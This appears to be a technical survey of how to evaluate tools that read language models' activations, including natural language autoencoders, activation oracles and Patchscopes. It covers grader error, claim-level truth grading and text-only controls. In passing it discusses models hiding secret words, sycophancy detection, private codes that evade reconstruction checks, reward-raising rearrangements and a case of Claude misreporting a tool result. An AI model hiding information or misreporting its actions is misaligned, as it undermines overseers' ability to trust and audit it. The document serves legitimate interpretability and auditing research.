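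Stress tests can find faults that a hand-graded sample misses. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered responses in ways that should change a judge's verdict, such as reversing the answer, and in ways that shouldn't, such as paraphrasing or adding blank lines. None of the four judge models they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks that tested both layout and wording changes, the judges did worse with layout changes. In a test on AI agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 94% of the corrected transcripts but only 69% of those with a subtle violation added.

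The judges were also more consistent on yes-or-no questions than on essay scores from 1 to 6, although many essay failures were near misses. The models are older and each test used only 10 to 16 items, so the exact rates matter less than the method. The layout test is particularly relevant because decoded outputs often contain fragments, repeated headings and odd punctuation.

### How small error rates add up

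A grader that is accurate on single outputs can be unreliable on whole transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if the grader accepted any of them. If the grader wrongly accepts a share f of descriptions and its errors are independent, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰.

| False positives per description | Transcripts wrongly flagged |
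|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 5% |
| 1% | About 39% |

Errors within a transcript are probably not independent, since the same unusual phrase may mislead the grader several times. The true error rate per transcript would then be lower than the rate calculated by assuming independence. If the grader always made the same error on all 50 descriptions of a transcript, a 1% error rate per description would also be a 1% error rate per transcript.

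Hand-grading a few hundred descriptions can't rule out a false-positive rate high enough to matter. Even if the grader had made no errors on 186 negative descriptions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.6% (at 95% confidence), which would be enough to flag more than half of all transcripts if errors were independent. Running the whole procedure on transcripts that should not be flagged is more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on 50 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged two, and they treated this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

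The any-of-50 rule flags a transcript if the hidden content appears in any of its 50 descriptions. The paper calls this rule arbitrary. The rule also raises the detection rate, since it would flag about 64% of transcripts even if the content appeared in only 2% of descriptions. Rates from this rule are therefore comparable only when the number of descriptions is the same.

Researchers can correct an overall rate if they know the grader's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀. If the true rate is θ, the grader accepts a share

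p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term counts true cases and the second counts false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 accepts 20% of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%. With this grader, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is higher. If no outputs contained the hidden content, the grader would still accept about 5% of them.

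Errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity carry over into the corrected rate. If the 20% came from 1,000 outputs and the two estimates came from 100 hand-graded examples each, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 22%. About two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the 100 examples without the content, so hand-grading more of those would help most.

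*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of estimates to compare different models. The same applies to readers, so each one needs its own hand-graded sample. Suppose two readers both recover the content 10% of the time and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. The grader's specificity is 0.95 for one reader's short word lists but 0.90 for the other's long descriptions. The raw rates are then 13.5% and 18%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.95 gives 10% and about 15%, so the second reader wrongly appears better.

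### Accuracy and AUC

For yes-or-no questions, accuracy depends on the threshold the reader uses to choose between the two answers. The oracle in Bauer and colleagues' sycophancy test tended to answer "No" whatever the question, so its accuracy was 0.50. Its AUC (another name for AUROC) was 0.83 because AUC depends only on how the oracle ranked the responses.

Suppose an oracle's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No" is −1, −2 and −4 on three sycophantic responses, and −3, −5 and −6 on three honest ones. Every difference is negative, so the oracle always answers "No" and its accuracy is 50%. But the sycophantic response has the higher difference in eight of the nine possible pairs of a sycophantic and an honest response, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. If researchers lowered the threshold for "Yes" from 0 to −2.5, accuracy would rise to 83%.

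Bauer and colleagues also found that AUC varied less than accuracy with the wording of the question, and they recommend it as the default. AUC better measures whether a reader's output contains a signal, but it doesn't describe the answers a user would get. Someone who reads this oracle's words sees only "No". To use the signal, they need to set a threshold using labelled cases, which must resemble the model under investigation.

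A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when the hidden content is rare. If 1% of responses are sycophantic, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 is right only about 15% of the time when it answers "Yes".

### Question wording and extra guesses

Scores can depend on how researchers phrase a question to the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their activation oracles' scores shift by about 10% after simple changes, such as asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" instead of asking whether it had acted out of ethical concern. The question about ethical concern suggests an answer, so it may help a reader find real content or lead it to agree with a false suggestion.

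Choosing the best of several wordings raises the score even if all are equally good. If three wordings have the same true accuracy and each measurement has a standard error of five percentage points, the best score will be about four points too high on average. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by choosing between their two wordings on separate validation prompts. Another option is to report the average and range across wordings, which also shows how much the result depends on phrasing.

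Extra guesses have a larger effect. If each guess has an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one of five will be right 41% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues allowed five guesses for the coded instruction and kept the best, but only one for the secret word, so the two scores are not comparable. Best-of-five is a fair measure if a user can easily check every guess, for example by trying each possible password. Five guesses are much less useful to an auditor who can't tell which one is right.

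An auditor who doesn't know the secret can choose an answer by checking whether repeated samples agree. Bauer and colleagues sampled an oracle ten times per question on the Taboo models and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer, so the oracle correctly answered about 18% of all questions, less than half as many as before. That may suit an auditor who plans to act on each finding. Agreement doesn't protect against a reader that makes the same mistake every time, as the oracles trained on Taboo models did when they were confident in the wrong word.

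## Grading individual statements for truth

A description can lead a grader to the right answer and still be mostly false. One text in Lek and colleagues' tests explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A test in which the grader has to identify the topic would count this description as a success, although all three names are wrong. Researchers grade each statement separately to measure such errors.

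### Splitting a description into claims

Lek and colleagues give a judge model the description and the source text up to the point where the activation came from. The judge splits the description into claims that each assert one thing, then labels every claim. In this table, only the name comes from the real description, and the other examples are invented:

| Label | When the judge uses it | Example |
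|---|---|---|
| Supported | The text states or implies the claim | The text gives a man's real name |
| Contradicted | The text is incompatible with the claim | His real name is Kristopher Ellis |
| Unsupported | The text does neither | He grew up in Ohio |
| Not assessed | The claim predicts later text or concerns the model's hidden computation | The model is trying to recall one of his songs |

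The judge must quote the exact evidence from the text when it labels a claim supported or contradicted, and anyone can then look up the quotation. An "unsupported" label comes with no quotation. If the judge overlooks the relevant passage, it counts a true claim as an error.

The main score is

error rate = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported).

Suppose a description contains eight claims, of which two are supported, one is contradicted, three are unsupported and two are not assessed. The error rate is 4/6, or 67%. A second score is the share of the description's tokens that belong to contradicted or unsupported claims, so longer ones count more.

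A claim can be true even if the source text doesn't support it. A Taboo model's secret word appears nowhere in its prompt, so a description that correctly named the word would usually be graded as unsupported. The same goes for a correct guess about an author's age. Researchers looking for hidden content should therefore grade the secret against its known answer and use the source text only to grade the rest of the description.

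This procedure tests only claims about the input. There is no equivalent test for claims about the model's thinking, because no passage in a transcript can show whether Claude was planning a rhyme or suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measure only claims about the input. Šekrst and Geld propose publishing the error rate for checkable claims and treating it as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible precaution, but as they acknowledge, nothing guarantees that the two rates are similar. NLAs are more accurate about broad themes than about names or quotations, and a claim that a model suspects a test is more like a theme.

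### How often descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues graded the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also had a judge answer questions about each source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, from the description alone:

| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims contradicted or unsupported | Tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
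| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two kinds of score are compatible because the judge needs only one good clue to answer a question about the topic. A description with one correct statement about the topic and nine false details would lead the judge to the right answer despite having an error rate of 90%.

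The error rate depends on the training run as well as the target model. The NLA that Lek and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate about nine percentage points lower than the released one. Zhang and Turner's NLA for the same model, described in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, did worse than both. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, even though the grader gave partial credit and skipped claims that it couldn't settle. NLAs for stronger models do better. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were correct, but only 28% of claims that name an entity and 24% of claims about specific details were.

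### Whether training makes the errors more common

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues found that it rose by up to 11 percentage points from its level after the warm start. Zhang and Turner saw a larger change, with the share of plausible claims in their NLA falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

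The choice of grader probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, but the groups that found an increase used two different graders, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The source of the warm-start summaries doesn't explain it well either. Lek and colleagues took theirs from a Qwen model, but Zhang and Turner took theirs from Claude, as Anthropic had done, and still saw accuracy fall.

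The target models are a more likely cause. Both increases occurred in open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, while the flat result came from more capable Claude models. The groups also trained for different lengths of time and on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

Another possibility is that training changes what the descriptions cover. Suppose that throughout training, claims about themes are right 64% of the time and claims about details 24% of the time. If half the claims are about themes, the overall error rate is 56%. If training adds details until only a quarter of the claims are about themes, the error rate rises to 66%, although the NLA is no less accurate on either kind. Reporting separate error rates for themes and details at each stage of training would test this explanation.

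The disagreement is also smaller than one of Lek and colleagues' main results suggests. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and a "confabulation index", but the index averages false claims with writing defects such as repetition and unfinished sentences. These defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per description, ending at about 1.4 to 1.6, so they account for most of the index's rise.

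More informative descriptions don't have to contain more errors. With Flow-NLA, the error rate stayed near or below its warm-start level while the descriptions became about as informative as those of the ordinary NLA. The results differ, but none of them shows that reconstruction training makes claims substantially more truthful.

### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much each claim contributes to reconstruction by changing one claim at a time. The score for a description is

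r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, h is the original, and the floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then rewrites one claim c so that it makes a different assertion, for example by replacing one name with another, and the test computes

drop = r(original description) − r(description with c changed).

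If the score falls from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim made almost no difference. Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose descriptions had an average score of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.05, changing the claim mattered in 2.1% of cases, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test based on reconstruction identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The edits also need checking, because one model that Dingeto tried made clean edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims appear to matter about seven times as often as they did. The model used for the final figures made clean edits 99.3% of the time.

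Larger changes to the description show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

The reconstructor therefore relies mostly on the general meaning of the description and very little on any one detail. Dingeto suggests that most of the details are not in the activation, because linear probes recovered specific facts with only about 6% accuracy after a correction for chance, and the general subject with about 18%. Since an activation in principle identifies the whole prompt, these results show only that the details are hard to read with a probe. But if the verbalizer can't read them either, it has to guess whenever it writes a name or a number, and the reward seldom penalises a wrong guess.

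An earlier experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. However, deleting a claim about a Korean king also removes the information that the text concerns Korean kings, while replacing him with a different Korean king keeps that information and may barely change the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that the deletion results fit a score that rewards closeness to the right region of activation space. True claims score well because they are usually close, but a false claim that is close also earns credit.

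Zhang and Turner's experiments support this reading. Besides adding a fixed sentence about Carthage, they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its warm-start summaries, which made the theme harder to remove. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the NLA's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. By contrast, in the NLA that started from deliberately false summaries, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Reinforcement learning removed words that didn't help reconstruction, whether or not they were true.

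### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld extend the argument to claims about the model's thinking. They imagine a description that lists words on which a state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list identifies the state, because the reconstructor can use it to roughly locate the activation. The explanation characterises the state by giving it a role in the model's behaviour.

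If the list of words is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the explanation does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt vector. A high score can therefore support the identification without supporting the explanation. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two in separate fields and marking every untested explanation as a hypothesis.

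One objection is that explanations sometimes do affect reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, the resulting change in the activation made Claude more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the reconstruction score would still depend only on where the words moved the vector. The evidence about the state's role came from the change in Claude's behaviour. Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is not a reason to believe the explanations in NLA descriptions, but it doesn't imply that those explanations are usually false.

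### Private codes

A false statement can also help reconstruction if the verbalizer and the reconstructor share a private code. To look for such codes, Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so the researcher knows every fact in them. Each story mentions a name, a place and an object before the position where the activation is taken, and an activity and an ending after it.

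In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description had a score of 0.94 but got only her name right:

| Statement in the description | Truth | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| The place is a market | Forest | 0.10 |
| The object is a mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
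| She finds a shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false statements and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" is the clearest example of a word working as a code. The activity comes later in the story, so the activation can't contain it, and "paint" must have given the reconstructor some other information.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's descriptions. For the kinds of fact that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements that had affected the score before still did, which suggests that the drop didn't happen just because the new reconstructor was worse. The codes appeared in all five runs of standard training.

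Codes form easily in a story with a fixed template and a small vocabulary, so this result doesn't show how common they are in ordinary NLAs. The released Qwen NLA showed little sign of them, since its reconstruction score stayed mostly intact when its descriptions were paraphrased. But Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule out a code that consistently swaps meanings. Using an independent reconstructor is a stronger test because it breaks any convention that only the original pair shares.

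### Telling a true account from a close false one

A partly false description might still help a reader reject a false account of a conversation. Denamganaï tested this with two released NLAs and about 95 real conversations for each. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then changed one or two of its claims to make fluent false versions. The new content could not appear in the conversation, and a judge who had read the conversation had to prefer the true account. Other judges ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description, only the transcript, or some other evidence.

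A true account may be recognisable from its wording alone, so Denamganaï also had each judge rank the accounts with evidence from the wrong conversation. The reported gain is

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence).

If a judge scores 0.40 with shuffled evidence and 0.55 with the right evidence, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

| Evidence and task | Gain |
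|---|---|
| Qwen NLA, finding the right conversation | 58% to 74% |
| Qwen NLA description, rejecting close rivals | 12% |
| Gemma NLA description, rejecting close rivals | About 25% |
| Transcript, rejecting close rivals | 92% to 100% |

Replacing the description with an activation oracle's answer gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%, so the problem is not limited to NLAs. Denamganaï attributes the NLA result to the training objective, which compares a rebuilt activation with one target and does not require the description to rule out a similar but false account.

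The paper's other formal results concern what a description could achieve at best. Let Y be the truth of an account that the transcript settles. Then

I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; transcript),

where I is mutual information. The model computes the activation from the transcript and the verbalizer writes from the activation alone, so neither step can add information about Y. A further proposition shows that the benefit to a reader depends on whether the reader and the NLA give the words the same meaning, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

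The transcript may not show whether a statement about a model's processing is true. Denamganaï tested a case that can be checked, by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a hint and running it again without the hint to see whether the hint had changed its answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its effect. This is a rare direct test of what NLAs can reveal about a model's processing, though it covers only one kind.

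### Filters for more reliable claims

The easiest improvement is to trust themes more than details. In the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, this raises the share of accurate claims from 24% to 64% with no further computation, but it discards information that some investigations need, such as a name or a codeword.

Claims that recur at several positions are also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often than false ones. They also used recurrence to interpret a case in which Claude misreported a tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude wrote the wrong result, so they concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy there, not that it had planned to deceive. Agreement across ten positions is weaker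 evidence than agreement across ten independent reports, because neighbouring activations are similar and may lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

For questions with a short answer, researchers can also keep only the answers on which repeated samples agree. This made an oracle far more precise on the Taboo word but left less than a fifth of the questions with an answer. Bauer and colleagues found that precision changed smoothly with the required level of agreement, so an auditor can loosen the threshold to keep more answers. The method is harder to apply to long descriptions, because the same content may be split into different claims in each sample. It can also favor vague answers, because samples are more likely to agree on a general statement. Conversely, when Bauer and colleagues changed their training data, the oracle's answers became more specific and its measured hallucinations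 at first increased. An error rate is therefore most informative alongside a measure of how specific the claims are.

Choosing the most truthful of several descriptions helps much less. Dingeto generated five descriptions of each activation, had a judge with access to the truth select the best, and used a separate judge to measure the result. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. If nearly every description is mostly false, picking one can't produce an accurate description.

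Rewarding accuracy during training has had mixed results. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for claims that mattered to the reconstruction. Both raised the training reward, but the share of such claims stayed at about 2% on the independent test. The verbalizer had only rearranged its sentences in ways that increased the reward. Bazzani and Mossing's late reward for true statements worked better, but it covers only claims that a judge can check against the text.

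### Training the target model to be readable

If an activation doesn't contain a fact in a readable form, improving the verbalizer may not help. Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model. During training, small linear classifiers try to predict chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to make them succeed:

total loss = language loss + w · classifier loss,

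where w sets how much the classifiers matter. The language loss measures how well the model predicts text. After training, Dingeto fits new probes to test whether the facts are readable, because the original classifiers could have adapted to the model in a way that no other reader shares.

On the synthetic stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on these models almost always described those facts correctly, and no private codes appeared. The NLAs still made false statements about events later in the story, but those statements had almost no effect on reconstruction.

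The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Dingeto trained it further to keep 64 common words readable. Probes detected whether one of these words had occurred in the recent text with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a control model. The words that an NLA named were correct 44% to 46% of the time, versus about 6% for the control. A probe on the same activations had a precision of about 80% when it found as many of the words as the NLA did, so the NLA's text still omitted or garbled much of the information in the activations.

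This suggests using the probe to check the text. On the RECAP model, a probe separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control. Dingeto also replaced true words with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score least. They lowered it about 87% less than random false words would. The probe still detected the false words on the RECAP model (AUC 0.952), but was at chance on the control (0.508).

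The RECAP model had no advantage for words outside the chosen list of 64. Even for the chosen words, the AUC fell from about 0.99 to about 0.84 after 250 steps of ordinary training without the classifiers. Applying the classifier loss at every tenth step preserved more of the protection, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 after 2,000 steps.

RECAP is therefore an option for developers who know in advance what they want to check and can keep training the model to expose it. An auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't know which content to choose. The experiments used common words and facts from stories, which have clear correct labels, unlike beliefs or intentions. Even for the chosen words, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so a probe could confirm that the model stored a word but not that the model used it.

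## Comparing with readers that never see the activation

When a judge checks decoded statements against the source text, a reader that only recovers the text can score well. The main control is to give the input text and the same question to a language model that never receives the activation. If this text-only model scores as well as the reader, the text alone was enough to get that score, so the test shows nothing about the target model's internals. The reader may still have used more than the text, but this test can't distinguish the two cases.

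The text-only model should be as capable as the reader, and it needs all the text that the target had processed by then. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a language model had to explain why Qwen was about to reconsider its reasoning. It answered none of 181 questions correctly when it saw only the few tokens whose activations the oracle received, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The oracle was much better than a model with only those few tokens at naming the tokens just before them (about 45% overlap against 19.5%), but the information it had recovered was more of the text.

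### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran this control on six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier work on readers. In each task, the target model reads a fragment such as "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the reader must supply a related fact, here the country's currency. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

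They tested Patchscopes, which receives one activation, and a reader trained on the LatentQA data, which receives the activations at every token position in a layer. The target, the readers and the text-only model were all based on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Llama answered from text recovered from the activations.

| Fact to name | Trained reader | Patchscopes | Text only | Recovered text |
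|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, the text-only model averaged 0.68 and the trained reader 0.61.

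Although the averages for Llama are equal, the trained reader did significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Its better results are weak evidence of access to internals, because the scoring rule favours it. LatentQA training teaches a reader to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

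Patchscopes did badly despite having more chances. The researchers inserted each activation into each of the 32 layers in turn and gave credit if any output contained the answer. Its average score was also unstable, rising from 0.38 to 0.49 when they ran the tests one after another instead of in parallel. Even the higher score was well below the text-only model's.

### Answering from recovered text

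The text-only model had the original text and the readers did not, so Li and colleagues tested whether the activations preserve enough of the text to answer from. They used 8.8 million passages to train an inverter, a model that reproduces the input text from the target's activations. They then applied it to the fact-retrieval fragments, which were not in its training data, and gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama.

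Given the activations at every position in layer 15, the inverter recovered the fragments almost word for word. Its BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases match the original, was 95 out of 100. Llama answered questions as accurately from the recovered text as from the original.

A single activation is much harder to invert, and the best inverter reached a BLEU score of only 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but gets the name wrong. Llama still averaged about 0.3 on these garbled texts. Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 when it was also limited to a single activation from layer 15 and one attempt.

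This experiment shows that a reader could answer these questions by inverting the activations, but not that the trained reader works this way, since two systems can get the same score by different methods.

### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

A reader that recovers the input text from an activation still needs a source for the answer to a question about it. To test whether the answer comes from the reader or the target model, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts that the reader didn't have. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and used 500 short training texts about each person. In one version, the facts suited the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up everything, including countries such as Veloria.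 They then gave the target only "My name is" followed by a name, and the reader had to supply the facts about that person.

These are the scores for naming the country:

| Facts the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Entirely invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reader's score of 0.72 is twice the text-only score, but the reader was apparently guessing from people's names. When Li and colleagues scored its answers about the target with shuffled facts, the answers got 0.03 against the shuffled facts and 0.94 against the original facts, which that target had never learned. If a target had learned that Aziz came from France, for example, the reader would usually still answer Pakistan.

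On the shuffled facts, Patchscopes seemed to do better for favourite sport (0.24) and board game (0.27). A text-only Llama that also had 32 attempts scored 0.19 on both, so most of this success probably came from repeated guessing among a few likely answers. Guessing also makes it harder to interpret the earlier result that a reader could name favourite foods the target had never learned. The reader's accuracy ranged from 12% to 45% across the six kinds of fact, each of which had at most ten possible answers.

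The zeros for invented facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned these facts, since it could complete sentences about them 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. But it may not have retrieved them while processing "My name is". In a follow-up, Li and colleagues trained both the target and the reader on invented people and tested the reader on people it hadn't seen. The reader averaged 0.24, and a probe fitted to the target's activations averaged 0.25. If even a probe can barely recover the facts, the activations may not hold them in a readable form, so the reader's failure is weak evidence that it ignores information in the activations.

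The three experiments show that these benchmarks can't determine whether a reader conveys privileged information. Readers may still sometimes convey it, and Li and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on more varied data did somewhat better than an untrained copy on the same kind of shuffled facts. Those facts were absent from both the prompt and the oracles' training data, so most of that small gain probably came from the activations.

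### Exact inversion and what an activation contains

Unlike Li and colleagues' inverter, the position-by-position search by Nikolaou and colleagues makes no mistakes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts. The search needs at most 10 × 32,000 = 320,000 attempts, because it fixes each token before moving on to the next. It uses gradients to order the tokens it tries, and on average it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It recovered every token of its test prompts, even from models with weights rounded to four bits.

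The search needs the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues do not give an efficient way to recover the prompt from the last activation alone, which they leave to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is only one correct answer, but that it is difficult to compute.

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that an activation determines the whole prompt also holds for an untrained model with random weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to show that two different prompts almost surely lead to different probabilities for the next token. These proofs assume exact numbers, whereas computers round them. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, however, rounding the weights never made two prompts produce the same activation.

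If a fact follows from the prompt, the claim that an activation "contains" it is almost uninformative, because the same is true of an untrained model's activations and of the output probabilities. The claim becomes informative when it specifies a limited reader and a comparison, for example that a linear probe can find the fact in a middle layer but not in the first one.

The same reasoning shows when a text-only model has to fail. A model computes its activation h from the text s and its weights θ:

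h = f(s, θ).

For a single model, θ is fixed and the text determines h. Once the text is known, the activation adds no information about any fact Y:

I(Y; h | s) = 0.

Suppose researchers train several copies of a model to keep different secrets w. The weights differ, so the same text s produces different activations h, and I(w; h | s) can be greater than zero. An activation reader then has information that no text-only model could get from s.

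This also explains why ties are common when the text-only model is a copy of the target, since the copy computes much the same activations on the way to its answer. Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter control, training a copy on the same task as the oracle but giving it the text instead of activations. In one early run, this copy did about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They point out that an oracle could help researchers locate information within a model or audit other models even if it never beat such a control.

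### When the text stays the same

The clearest successes for activation readers come from tests where the activation changes and the text doesn't. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used three copies of the same model, each hiding a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and gave them identical prompts asking for the secret. The activation descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A text-only model would receive the same input for all three copies, so it couldn't favour the right word for each.

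Text inversion can't explain this result, but a lasting trace of the training might. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports such traces. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore vary the model's task. Some of their prompts tell a Taboo model to think about its word without revealing it, while others have it write uninformative text or answer an unrelated request.

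Steering also separates the activation from the text, because researchers put the information directly into the activations. A language model that read only Qwen's output missed the weak pirate direction that the oracle detected.

Beating a text-only model is less convincing when nobody has changed the target's weights or activations. In Bauer and colleagues' test, an oracle with enough activations explained changes in reasoning better than Qwen3-8B did from the full text, but part of its advantage may come from practice at answering such questions. The tests of author age, book period and native language have a similar limitation.

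Li and colleagues also suggest building a test from inputs on which the target and the reader's underlying model give different answers. If the reader switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them.

### Activations from the wrong input

A reader can also score well by guessing. To measure this, researchers keep the question and replace the activation with one from a different input (a shuffled control). Suppose 80% of the movie reviews in a test are positive and the reader always answers "positive". It scores 80% with both the right activations and the shuffled ones, so the activations contributed nothing to its score. A shuffled control would reveal the same problem in an oracle from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems and kept giving 10 and 12, whether the right answer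 was 138 or −8,369.

Shuffling activations between inputs doesn't rule out text inversion. A shuffled activation carries the wrong input's text, so a reader that recovers text would do worse, just as one that reads internal computation would.

A reader can also take its answer from the question. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to some of their questions. The trained reader corrected a tentative suggestion that the currency for the New Zealand coin was the forint, but it agreed when told in another question that the currency must be the shekel.

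### Untrained readers

Testing an untrained copy of the reader shows how much of the score comes from abilities the underlying model already had. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in its own activations. A judge compared the descriptions with existing labels and gave them an average score of 76 out of 100. An untrained copy scored 40, even with the best of five insertion strengths. Reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5, so the trained reader had done more than memorise labels.

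Llama also described its own features better than Qwen3-8B described them after the same training (70). The gap was much wider for whole activations, where Llama scored 50 and Qwen 21 on a test of how well the description predicts when a direction is active. The researchers attribute this to privileged access, meaning that a model can explain its own internals better than another model can. Part of the advantage may come from familiarity with the format, since fitting a map between the two models' activations beforehand raised the score of a larger Llama from 13 to 34. None of these comparisons includes a text-only model, so they don't show that the descriptions contain information beyond the input.

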